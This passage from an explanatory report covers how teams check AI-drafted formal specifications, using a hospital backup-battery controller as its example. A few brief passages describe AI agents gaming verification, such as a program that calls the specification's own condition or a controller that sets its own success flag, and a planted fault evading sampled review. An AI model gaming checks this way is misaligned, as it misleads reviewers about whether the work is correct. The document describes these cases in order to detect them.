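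The Virginia driving code is the closest thing to a large test on real safety rules, and its 83.9% is an upper limit. For each formula, Saha and colleagues generated one sequence of events that broke it, and reviewers decided whether that sequence violated the law. A formula that is far too weak can pass this check. For the battery, a draft that forbids only a completely empty store on an ordinary day would still permit a reserve of 1 MWh, but it would pass because an empty store does violate the hospital's requirement.

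Other tests aimed at safety-critical systems are tiny. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) compares six models on 15 requirements, so one answer changes a model's score by nearly seven percentage points.

Scores also fall as the systems grow. In Bisharat and colleagues' test, three leading models from 2025 averaged 25% on basic systems and 2% on harder ones. Newer models will probably do better, especially at matching names. The task was also harder than drafting one property, since each answer had to describe a whole system. Agents can also leave out properties that matter. *VeriBench* tests agents on complete verification projects in Lean, and an AI judge estimated that the theorems they chose to prove covered at most 11% of what the reference theorems covered.

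Under the workload formula, AI drafting saves time only if each property needs fewer than about 4.4 rounds of review. A success rate of 77.8% means 1.3 rounds, 52% means 1.9 and 26% means 3.8. A rate of 16% would mean 6.3 rounds, which is slower than drafting by hand. Supplying the right names could therefore determine whether AI drafting saves time.

For the battery, the model's accuracy depends on how the requirement is worded. A sentence in controlled English, with a number, a time limit and defined terms, resembles the short, unambiguous instructions on which the best system scored above 95%. "The hospital must always have backup" is also short but can be read in many ways, and even a stronger model can't determine which one the hospital meant. Before the model starts, people do most of the work that makes AI drafting reliable.

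Drafts that score highest on an automated check may still need review. Wang and colleagues built a filter for signal temporal logic that translates each formula back into English and compares the result with the original instruction. It combines that comparison with the agreement among repeated drafts to decide whether to accept or withhold the draft. They set the filter so that at most 10% of all instructions would lead to an accepted draft that was wrong, and it accepted 34.7% of the drafts. At that rate, it would accept 694 drafts for 2,000 properties, and up to 200 of those (29%) could be wrong. On plain linear temporal logic, where more than half of the translations were wrong, the filter could not meet the 10% limit and withheld everything. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with relying on the verifier. Only 42.3% of the AI-written specifications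 whose code the verifier had accepted passed three further checks of their meaning.

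## Checking drafts by machine before people read them

Once AI does the drafting, review takes most of the remaining hours, so a team saves time if programs reject faulty drafts before anyone reads them. As a made-up example, suppose half the drafts are correct and automatic checks catch 80% of the faulty ones without rejecting any correct ones. Of every 100 drafts, reviewers would then read 50 correct and 10 faulty, so a property would need an average of 1.2 reviews instead of 2. Twenty specialists would finish the 2,000 properties in about four months instead of seven.

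Cheap checks should run first, because it makes no sense to spend hours of computing on a formula that compares megawatts with megawatt-hours.

| Check | Fault it looks for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, types and references | Malformed text, wrong units, missing variables | Milliseconds |
| Consistency | Properties that cannot all hold | One solver run, or a much longer one if it covers every possible controller |
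| Vacuity | A property that holds because its situation never arises | One or two extra verifier runs per property |
| Blind translation | A formula that differs from the requirement | Two calls to an AI model per property |
| Examples | Good behaviour rejected, bad behaviour accepted | Seconds to run, hours or days to write |
| Mutation | A proof that still succeeds after deliberate damage | Dozens of verifier runs |
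| Comparison with records | A world model that does not match reality | About an engineer-week for one piece of software |

### Syntax, types and missing references

A parser rejects malformed text. A type checker rejects undefined names and, if the vocabulary gives every variable a unit, formulas that mix units. Neither can distinguish between the three drafts of the hospital's reserve rule, because all three are well formed.

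A program can also check which variables a formula mentions. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a checker, written in about 300 lines of code, for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a postcondition states what must be true of a program's result. The checker gives its strongest warning if no postcondition mentions the input or if none restricts the output. For example, a postcondition for sorting that requires only ascending order never mentions the original list, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

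Goldweber and colleagues tested the specifications of six published systems and found ten faults, and this simple checker pointed to five of them. The specification for Amazon's encryption library would have allowed an encryption routine that returns a single zero byte for every message. The library's code appeared to be correct, so testing it would not have revealed the gap. For the battery, a similar checker could flag any property that includes nothing the controller can influence, and any variable that is missing from every property, such as the position of the hospital's switch.

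Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for "verified" code combines the answers to three separate questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. They answer the second with a test that takes less than 10 milliseconds. The program must have at least one postcondition, and at least one postcondition must name a predicate or function that the separate specification file defines. (A predicate is a named condition, such as "hospital supplied".)

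They applied the test to their own reproduction of Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, in which an AI model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each task in HumanEval, a collection of 164 short tasks, and in two other collections.

| Collection | Attempts the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
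|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The verifier worked correctly on these programs, but it had little to prove beyond properties such as termination. The pipeline never prompted the model to write postconditions of this kind, and its worked example had only test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the metric rather than the pipeline. They also warn that a postcondition can lack a reference and still be meaningful. For example, a clause stating that the result is twice the input fails their test, while a named predicate that is always true passes it. A team should review a draft that fails rather than delete it.

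AI agents can also satisfy a specification without doing the work. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes a formal condition for eligibility and another writes a program that should work out eligibility independently. If the program just calls the first model's condition, the proof succeeds by construction, so an automatic audit removes those cases. Similarly, if "hospital supplied" is a flag that the battery's controller sets, the controller can satisfy the property by setting the flag, so the name should refer to power measured at the hospital's connection.

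### Contradictions and impossible demands

To check that properties are consistent, a solver searches for one sequence of events that satisfies them all. If none exists, the properties conflict. For forty properties, this replaces the 13 hours a reviewer would need to compare every pair. It also catches cases where three properties conflict even though any two of them are compatible.

Passing this test is weak evidence, because the solver may find an easy sequence of events, such as a year without outages, which satisfies both "supply the hospital during an outage" and "restore the 8 MWh reserve within 6 hours of an outage". A stronger check treats the properties as a game in which the surroundings determine when the grid fails and the controller determines what the battery does. The program looks for a controller that satisfies the properties whatever the surroundings do. Specialists call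 a specification realizable if such a controller exists.

The hospital's rules fail this check. If the grid repeatedly fails for four hours and returns for only ten minutes, each outage uses 8 MWh and the battery barely recharges in between. Even a full 40 MWh battery runs down after five or six outages, and no controller can then restore the reserve in time. The team has to relax a property or add an assumption to the world model, such as a limit of two outages a week. People should make that choice, because it determines which outages the hospital is not protected against.

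Realizable properties can still be wrong. The mistaken draft G(E ≥ 8) passes this check, for example.

The computing time for such games can grow extremely fast with the length of the properties, so engineers often check a small version of the system. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) points out that a model checker covers only the configuration the user sets up, and runs quickly only on small ones, such as three computers. A conflict that appears only with four battery modules would not show up in a model with three. A proof can cover every size. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, reports that automated provers improved so much in the summer of 2026 that engineers now have a decent chance of getting a proof instead. The best AI model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest targets in TLAPS-Bench, which come from descriptions of real systems.

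The checking programs have faults too. Konnov (2026) reports in *Who checks the model checkers?* that developers were still finding non-trivial bugs this year in TLC and Apalache, two model checkers for TLA+. Konnov's FuzzTLA project automatically generates specifications and compares the two programs' results. A battery team could likewise run two checkers on each important property and investigate any differences in the results.

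### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Consider the property that the hospital has power in every outage:

G(outage → hospital supplied)

Suppose an engineer builds the world model from a year of records in which the grid never failed. No run of the model contains an outage, so the implication holds vacuously. The verifier accepts the property for every controller, including one that has sold all its energy and one whose cable to the hospital was never connected, and reports the same success as it would for a controller that works.

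Engineers can detect this by asking the verifier to prove G(no outage). If it succeeds, the original property cannot fail. They can also replace the right side with something that is never true:

G(outage → false)

If the altered property still passes, the first proof did not depend on the hospital's supply. The two tests are equivalent for this formula, but replacement also works on longer formulas. A program can replace each part in turn and report those that don't affect the result. Once the engineer adds outages to the model, the altered property fails, and the verifier can produce a sequence containing an outage.

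Vacuous properties were common long before AI began writing properties. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites IBM engineers who found that, when they first verified a hardware design, about 20% of formulas typically held trivially. Another warning sign, which *P³* (2026) uses for AI-written properties in Lean, is that the prover's simplest automatic steps are enough to prove the property.

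Impossible assumptions have the same effect. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable. The battery's world model could go wrong in the same way if one assumption limits the sensor's error to 2 °C and another, copied from a different data sheet, puts every reading at least 3 °C too high. No state satisfies both, so every property is provable. Engineers can detect this by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone.

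These tests miss properties that are only partly vacuous. For example, a world model might contain outages, but only ones that begin with a full battery. To catch this, the team can use the verifier to search for a run in which an outage begins with exactly 8 MWh stored, the hospital draws 2 MW and the cells are already hot. If the model has no such run, the proof does not cover the case that matters most.

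### Translating the formula back into English

None of the checks described so far compares the formula with the requirement. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one AI model translate a formal text into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement without seeing the formal text. Hiding the requirement from the first model matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the formal text.

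The test material included 182 Dafny examples with a deliberate mismatch between the English and the formal text, and all of them passed the verifier. The blind method flagged 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful examples. These rates average 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts. If half of 2,000 drafts were faulty and the same rates applied, the method would pass 972 drafts, 55 of them faulty, and send back 83 good ones.

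The rates would probably be worse for the battery, because Amster and colleagues used textbook programs and competition mathematics, whose meaning is settled. Even then, the method caught only 88.4% of the mismatches on Lean. With the strongest judge they tested, showing the judge the formal text as well worked no better than a single call with detailed instructions. Translation also can't resolve an ambiguity in the original requirement. A judge could accept "the battery keeps 8 MWh whenever the grid is working" as a match for "the hospital must always have backup", although it leaves out supplying the backup power.

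### Examples that must pass or fail

Once the hospital manager approves the battery's behaviour in a three-hour outage, a program can test every later draft on the same sequence of events. The team also needs sequences that a correct draft must reject, such as one in which power returns at 17:00 but the battery reaches 8 MWh only at midnight, an hour late.

The same idea works for programs. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with formal specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Their tool Post2Exe converts a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and accepts or rejects the pair. They run this program on two sets of tests. If it rejects a correct output, the postcondition is too strict, and if it accepts a wrong one, the postcondition is too weak.

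Wrong outputs come from three sources. An AI model writes five plausible but flawed solutions to each problem, another tool makes small alterations to the correct solution, and a program changes correct answers directly. The median problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that were too weak, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness. In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8, which are not positions. The tool converts 85% of the postconditions, and people have to review the rest, such as those about infinitely many values.

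Vempaty and colleagues used tests like these to answer their third question, whether the specification captures what the user wanted. Their pipeline, which uses seven AI agents, enforces the reference test, so every component it ships as verified has passed that test. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one collection of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. These failures could come from poor specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or mistakes in the tests, and the figures do not separate these causes.

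The remaining 1,316 programs on VeriContest passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) had specifications that also met the benchmark's standard, which requires passing Post2Exe and a comparison of input conditions with the reference. This matters for the battery because the company may retrain the controller and prove the new version against the old specification. If that specification is weak, a worse controller could also be proved to meet it, even if the weakness did no harm with the first controller.

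Some properties cover too many cases to run as a program. For these, Goldweber and colleagues write a small proof that the specification accepts or rejects one case. If the proof fails, they try to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, it confirms a fault in the specification. Of 70 such proofs on small specifications, 49 needed no extra help.

The method also exposed three faults in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on an Ethereum network agree even if some are malicious. One fault stopped the modelled attacker from forwarding signatures that a real attacker could copy. The other two permitted messages with signatures that nobody had given. The faults offset one another, so the proof of the whole system succeeded. Correcting only the first made it fail. A battery model could hide a similar pair of errors, such as cells that warm too slowly and a cooling system that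 is too weak.

### Damaging the system or the property on purpose

Mutation testing makes a small deliberate change and repeats the proof, which should now fail. The replacement test for vacuity is a simple example. Engineers can mutate the system, as *MutDafny* (2025) does with Dafny programs. This table lists some changes to the battery's controller.

| Change to the controller | Property that should now fail |
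|---|---|
| It sells the last 8 MWh on an ordinary day | The reserve |
| It starts supplying the hospital after 60 seconds | The 10-second limit |
| It stops supplying after three hours | The 4-hour supply |
| It reports 2 MWh more than the battery holds | The accuracy of the reserve figure |
| It switches between charging and discharging every minute | None |

The last change survives because none of these properties mentions wear on the cells. The team has to decide whether that is acceptable.

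Past faults make good mutations because they are known to happen. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from real software repairs, requires each specification to reject the code from before the repair. The specifications rejected all 1,709 old versions, along with 25,163 of 25,457 artificial alterations (just under 99%). For the battery, the company could reconstruct earlier versions of the controller from its incident reports.

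A mutation can survive for reasons other than a weak property. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) had an AI model write properties for hardware designs. In every round, they made 20 alterations to each design and showed the model the ones its properties missed, so that it could strengthen the properties. On six of seven designs, the properties caught at least 90% of the valid alterations. On a memory controller they caught only 36.8%, because some timing changes had no visible effect within the clock cycles that the proof covered. Similarly, a property that covers 24 hours of the battery's operation would miss a change that damages the cells over months.

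A high score also doesn't guarantee a good specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that catching a mutation shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output. A model that keeps strengthening properties until no mutation survives may end up describing the present controller in so much detail that the specification would reject a better one.

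Goldweber and colleagues alter the specification instead, since it is usually much shorter than the program. Their tool makes a property stricter and checks whether the original proof still succeeds. If it does, the system does more than the original property requires, and someone has to decide whether the extra behaviour matters. Suppose the battery's proof still succeeds after the tool raises the required reserve from 8 to 12 MWh, because the present controller keeps a margin. The hospital may be relying on that margin without knowing that the company could remove it and still meet the specification.

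To limit false alarms, the tool discards alterations that are looser than the original, equivalent to it or vacuous. Of the 61 that survived across all the specifications, 13 were false alarms. One of the others revealed that the specification of a verified file server allowed the server to answer certain requests with an error every time. A person took one to two hours to go from first reading the code to confirming that fault. Small specifications took less than half a minute to compute, but the two largest systems took between 80 and 191 minutes per run on a cluster of 21 servers.

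### Comparing the world model with recorded behaviour

A world model can pass all the checks above and still describe the wrong system. For example, the open-source data store etcd uses its own version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data identical on several computers. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of etcd's version, it returned essentially the one in the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

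Trace validation detects such mismatches in software. Engineers record the program's states while it runs, and a model checker searches for a run of the model that matches the record. If there is none, either the program or the model is wrong. According to *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025), engineers at Microsoft did this for one specification in about an engineer-week, with little help from specialists. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a system at the software company Datadog that runs this comparison continuously and found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

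The most ambitious recent example also concerns Raft, a protocol that researchers proved correct years ago. Yet the testing company Antithesis kept finding bugs in every major implementation it tried. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* explains that the formal description covers the core protocol but omits details such as replacing a failed computer or corrupted network messages.

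For *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), Antithesis had Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ models of two widely used Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp, directly from their code. Engineers then alternated between model checking, test runs and attempts at proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They stopped when the main safety properties were provable and every test run agreed with the model. People reviewed those properties, chose which features to model and set the scenarios for model checking. The result covers the modelled features of the patched designs, but does not prove the code itself correct.

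Both stopping conditions were necessary. A model that allows any behaviour matches every record, but it supports no useful proof. If the model instead rules out all failures, it supports any proof but soon contradicts a record. Kuppe cautions in *Trace Validation* that even full agreement covers only the recorded executions.

That limit matters more for the battery. Antithesis can make a computer fail thousands of times in a simulated network, but the company can't overheat thousands of real cells. A year of readings taken every minute gives over half a million chances to catch the hottest cell warming by more than 1 °C in a minute. But if the grid failed only once that year, probably in mild weather and with healthy cells, the same records can't be used to check whether the model is right about a long outage in a heatwave.

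## Reviewing specifications with people

A draft such as G(E ≥ 8) can pass every automatic check and still be the wrong rule, in which case someone at the hospital has to tell the team.

Specification review also turns up questions that nobody has answered yet. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests small language models on temporal logic, lists ambiguous requirements for which the model's formula and the expected formula are both plausible but not equivalent. A benchmark can count the expert's formula as right, but the battery's engineer has no authority to settle such cases. Suppose one outage ends at 18:00 and another begins at 21:00, when the battery has refilled only half the reserve. The drafter has made no mistake, because the agreed sentence allows six hours for refilling. Rereading the formula won't show whether the hospital accepts the risk, so the reviewer has to recognise that the hospital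 must decide.

Readers used to get some of this scrutiny without having to arrange it. Keles points out that when a research group announced a verified compiler or kernel, people assumed it had proved something nontrivial, because the work was hard and the group's reputation depended on it. Peer reviewers and later users then examined the definitions. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those informal checks can cover. The battery company will have to organise and pay for its own review.

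### How well people read temporal logic

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a task close to specification review. Each participant saw positions in a simple game of capture the flag and rules in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some plan that followed them would lose, or no plan could follow them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

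The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to call rules valid, and they usually misjudged rules that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had thought of one winning plan. A hospital manager could make the same mistake by approving the reserve rule after imagining an ordinary evening when the battery recharges in time. The manager should instead look for the worst controller that the rule permits.

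Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who knew the subject well were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The experiment was hard in some ways, because participants had only just learned the game and the rules, at 17 to 49 symbols each, were longer than most of the battery's properties. But the field had little contrary evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

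*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied short single formulas, which are easier. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a research talk and the audience didn't notice. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions and answered one another's. Three later rounds used the most revealing of these questions.

| Participants | Errors turning formulas into English | Errors turning English into formulas |
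|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas is easier than writing them, which favours having AI write them and people read them. But even at the researchers' error rate, a reader would misunderstand about six of the battery's forty properties.

One common misreading was of "x until y". In temporal logic, it requires y to happen at some point, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 read it as allowing y never to happen. For the battery, "supply the hospital until the grid returns", written with this operator, would require the grid to return, which no controller can guarantee. The automatic check for impossible demands would expose this error if the world model includes outages that never end.

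Readers also assumed an "always" that the formula lacked, so a reviewer may not notice that a draft has no outer G (the "always" operator). A program can flag every property without one.

A third mistake is to overlook that a formula can be satisfied vacuously. One formula required that whenever a red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the step after. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, although a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues think people might avoid this error if they also had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it. A battery team could easily require both sequences before approving a formula.

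Familiar names can mislead too. Siu and colleagues describe older studies in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real things. An engineer who reads "hospital supplied" may think of a working hospital, when the term might be defined as a voltage at one cable. This is another reason to read the vocabulary first. Newer languages may not be easier to read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which engineers and AI models would read the same five specifications in Lean and in another formal language, but it has no results yet.

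### Reading with an AI's explanation

One remedy is to have an AI model explain each formula in plain English. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this on 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions with AI-written postconditions and decided whether each postcondition described its function correctly. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

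The incorrect postconditions in this experiment were too strict, since each rejected at least one correct result. Siu and colleagues' participants had trouble with rules that were too weak, so people evidently miss both kinds of fault.

These rates would make review a poor filter. Suppose automatic checks leave 50 correct drafts and 10 faulty ones. A reader with the same accuracy would approve 37 of the correct drafts and 5 of the faulty ones, and send back 13 correct drafts. The share of faulty drafts would fall only from 17% before review to 12% among those approved.

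Reviewers would probably be more accurate if they took longer. Participants spent about two minutes on each question, whereas the workload formula allows four hours for a round of review. Those who caught a faulty postcondition took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. More experienced programmers were not detectably more accurate, so hiring senior staff may not help unless they also get more time.

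The explanations did not help. Even comments exactly equivalent to the postcondition's code produced no significant improvement over no comment. A better AI model might write clearer comments than these, but not more accurate ones. When a comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without a comment, and confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25.

Siu and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler method. They replaced the symbols with English words and put each clause on its own line. Participants preferred this version but were no more accurate with it. The difficulty seems to be working out what a rule permits, which readers still have to do after the rule is translated.

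Confident readers may give high ratings to faulty specifications, which is a reason to distrust studies that ask people only whether they like a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 reviewers rated specifications for 14 functions without knowing which tool had written them. They gave the AI-written ones high ratings for capturing what the programs should do.

### When the explanation repeats the drafter's mistake

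An explanation of a formula is most dangerous when it comes from the model that wrote the formula. Suppose the model leaves out the reserve requirement's six-hour exception and writes G(no outage → E ≥ 8). If the model then explains the formula with the requirement still in its context, it may write that the battery keeps 8 MWh while the grid is working and has six hours to recharge after an outage. The manager compares the explanation with the requirement and finds no difference, because the model took the exception from the requirement, not from the formula.

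Hiding the requirement from the explaining model, as in the blind translation check, removes the easiest way for this error to occur. Using a model from another company reduces the chance that both models share a misunderstanding. A team can also translate formulas into English without AI. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) does this with fixed grammatical rules to build its test questions. Such rules would translate the faulty draft as "always, if there is no outage, then E is at least 8", which is clumsy but makes the missing exception easy to see.

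The team can test an explanation as well. If the battery had six hours to recharge, as the explanation says, the formula would allow 2 MWh in store at the moment power returns. A program that evaluates the formula on a sequence of events with 2 MWh in store at that moment will report a violation, which proves the explanation wrong. AI models may be able to do this evaluation for richer languages, where it is harder to automate. In *SaltBench* (2026), a Gemini model judged whether outputs satisfied the specifications of Lean programs and was right in all 137 scored cases. The model had to work out what the specifications required, but it did not have to judge whether they matched what people wanted.

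Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to translate between formal and ordinary language and thought the risk of losing subtleties was manageable. That is plausible for a team that tests its explanations, but hard to reconcile with the experiments if reviewers only read the explanations.

### Judging behaviour instead of formulas

The alternative is to show people what a formula permits and ask whether they would accept it, as with the three-hour outage that distinguished the drafts of the reserve rule.

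Kaufman and Murali used a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty postcondition mishandled duplicates, and only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error. Lahiri illustrates the TiCoder tool with almost the same task. The tool shows the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, with 2, 2 as a possible answer. The user rejects it, which settles how to treat duplicates. This is an illustration, not a controlled comparison, and the tool has to find the right example first. But the user can respond in seconds without using formal logic. In TiCoder's small user study, developers also reported a lower mental load.

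*Fighting AI with AI* (2025) applies the idea to safety requirements. Its assistant, REACT, finds several readings of an ambiguous sentence and shows the user how they differ without displaying the underlying logic.

No finite set of examples can show that a rule has no deadline, a mathematical limit that *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) explores. Suppose the manager approves a sequence in which the reserve is full again after ten hours. The rule might be that the reserve must refill eventually, or that it must refill within eleven hours. Approving a longer refill could rule out eleven hours, but a later deadline, such as twelve, would still be possible. The problem matters less for safety properties, which should have deadlines. If time is measured in whole minutes, the manager can locate the battery's limit with two sequences, by accepting a refill that takes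 exactly six hours and rejecting one that takes a minute longer.

In practice, people judge only the situations they see. If every sequence begins with cool cells and a full reserve, the manager won't consider a hot afternoon after heavy trading. So the program should choose sequences that come near the limits of each property and include the combinations engineers fear most.

### Having two teams write the formula

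Two people can also work separately, each writing a formula for the same requirement, and have a program compare the two formulas, as Saha and colleagues do with AI models. Like the models, the people need a shared vocabulary.

The researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study got 28% of the formulas wrong. If the two engineers had the same error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8% of the formulas, and the program would catch every case in which only one was wrong. Real errors overlap more. Leaving out an "always" was the most common writing mistake in all three later rounds, so two engineers may well leave out the same one. They may also share an assumption about an ambiguous sentence, especially if they work for the same company.

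Writing even one formula by hand for each of 2,000 properties, to compare with the AI's draft, would take 20,000 hours at 10 hours each. That is more than the 17,000 hours that AI drafting and two rounds of ordinary review take altogether. But the method would take only about 60 hours for the six or so properties that protect one hospital's supply.

| Method | Time per property | Faults it catches best | Faults it tends to miss |
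|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | About 2 minutes in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, hours in a careful review | Missing clauses and wrong numbers | Bad behaviour that a plausible rule permits |
| Reading an English translation | About 20 seconds longer in the same experiment | Differences from the requirement's wording | The same ones, and errors that the explainer repeats |
| Judging behaviours | Perhaps a few minutes per sequence | Wrong deadlines and missing exceptions | Situations that nobody shows the reviewer |
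| Writing it twice | About 10 hours for each extra formula | One drafter's slips | Misunderstandings that both drafters share |

For most properties, a team short of time would do best to have stakeholders judge a few behaviours and have one engineer read the formula and look for a harmful controller that satisfies it. Once someone has found the faults, correcting them is worth the effort. *ATA* (2025) describes AI agents that turn written rules into formal ones and then follow them. The system's score rose from 72.94 to 87.17 when people corrected the errors they had identified in the formal rules.

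### The tools that Safeguarded AI is funding

ARIA is paying for software to support this work. In February 2025, Dalrymple's programme called for proposals, offering three to six teams a total of £14.2 million for these interfaces and the system that stores and checks the formal text. The interface projects were to run for 30 months from June 2025, until about the end of the programme, with a decision after the first year on whether each should continue. According to ARIA's programme page, Ammann's appointment as director did not change these contracts.

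The call was for tools to elicit specifications from stakeholders, draft them with AI assistants, revise them after a counterexample, and spot-check sample behaviours. Ammann's 2026 thesis adds tools that direct people's attention to the choices that need it and record where each choice came from. For the battery, such a tool might show the manager a second outage at 21:00 with 4 MWh stored, show the engineer the formula and the assumed charging rate, and show both of them who chose the six-hour limit.

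One of the interfaces is UHURA, from the start-up HASH. The company also works on drug supply chains and has interviewed more than 80 people in that industry. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), founder Dei Vilkinsons says the hardest problem is finding the right level of detail. A supply chain that looks like ten steps may have fifty, with twenty branches, and different users need to see different amounts of it. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's technical chief, adds that colleagues can take a long time to discover they mean different things by "specification".

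Hiding detail is risky because a summary that omits a condition can make readers both less accurate and more confident, an effect Kaufman and Murali measured. A good interface would let the manager ignore the charging equipment but would always show any exception to the hospital's supply.

The call proposed that other teams in the programme review the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance. Such reviews are a sensible way to find out whether people will use a tool, but they are weak evidence of whether people catch errors with it, because people's confidence in these experiments had little to do with their accuracy. ARIA could learn more by planting known faults in specifications and counting how many the users find.

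### Checking a sample

Each property takes two 4-hour rounds to review, so reviewing all 2,000 takes 16,000 hours. A team short of time might review 300 chosen at random, which takes 2,400 hours.

If the reviewers find no faults in a random sample of 300 properties, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the properties, or 20 of the 2,000, are faulty. The chance that the sample contains no faulty properties is about (1 − p)^300, where p is the share of all the properties that are faulty, and that chance is 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. An exact calculation gives a limit of 18 faulty properties instead of 20, because the sample is 15% of the total.

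This assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did, the sample provides only as much evidence as 150 properties reviewed without missing a fault.

| Share of faults that reviewers notice | Upper bound on the faulty share | Faulty properties out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 20 |
| Half | 2% | 40 |
| One in ten | 10% | 200 |

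The team can estimate the detection rate by planting faults. If reviewers find 10 of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound rises to about 74 faulty properties. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

With perfect reviewers, finding one real fault in the sample of 300 raises the upper bound from 20 faulty properties to about 32. The team should then look for the cause, such as a definition that other drafts also use, correct every affected draft and draw a new sample, rather than correct that one property and declare the sample clean.

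Sampling is unacceptable for any property whose failure could kill someone. One of the 20 undetected faults might be in the 10-second limit on restoring the hospital's power. To be 95% sure that none of the 2,000 properties is faulty, even perfect reviewers would have to read 1,900 of them. Sampling is also poor protection against sabotage, because a single planted fault has an 85% chance of being outside a sample of 300. The team should at least draw the sample after the drafts are final, so that nobody knows in advance which properties reviewers will read.

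Reviewing every property that protects lives and a sample of the rest can still save most of the time. If six of each battery's forty properties protect lives, fifty batteries have 300 such properties and 1,700 others. Reviewing all 300 and a random 300 of the others takes 4,800 hours, less than a third of the time a full review takes. If the sites share most of their properties, the team may not need to sample at all, because reviewing the 530 distinct properties in the earlier example takes only 4,240 hours.

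### Who signs off

Several people must approve the battery's specification, because no one person can answer every question about it. An engineer who did not draft a formula can confirm that it matches the agreed sentence. Whoever measured the cells can vouch for the world model. The hospital has to say whether the behaviours it has seen are acceptable, and the company has to say whether it will bear the cost. Before the controller goes into service, one named person should confirm that all of them have signed and that no question is still open.

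The second outage shows why the hospital needs to sign the specification itself. The engineer can tell the hospital that, if the grid fails again at 21:00, the battery will last two hours instead of four. The hospital could accept that and rely on its diesel generator. It could ask for the battery to refill in two hours, which would draw 4 MW from a grid that has just recovered. Or it could ask for a reserve of 16 MWh. The company can put a price on each option, but it profits from the smallest reserve and should not choose for the patients. If the engineer picks one reading without telling anyone, just to finish the formula, the engineer has made the choice for everybody.

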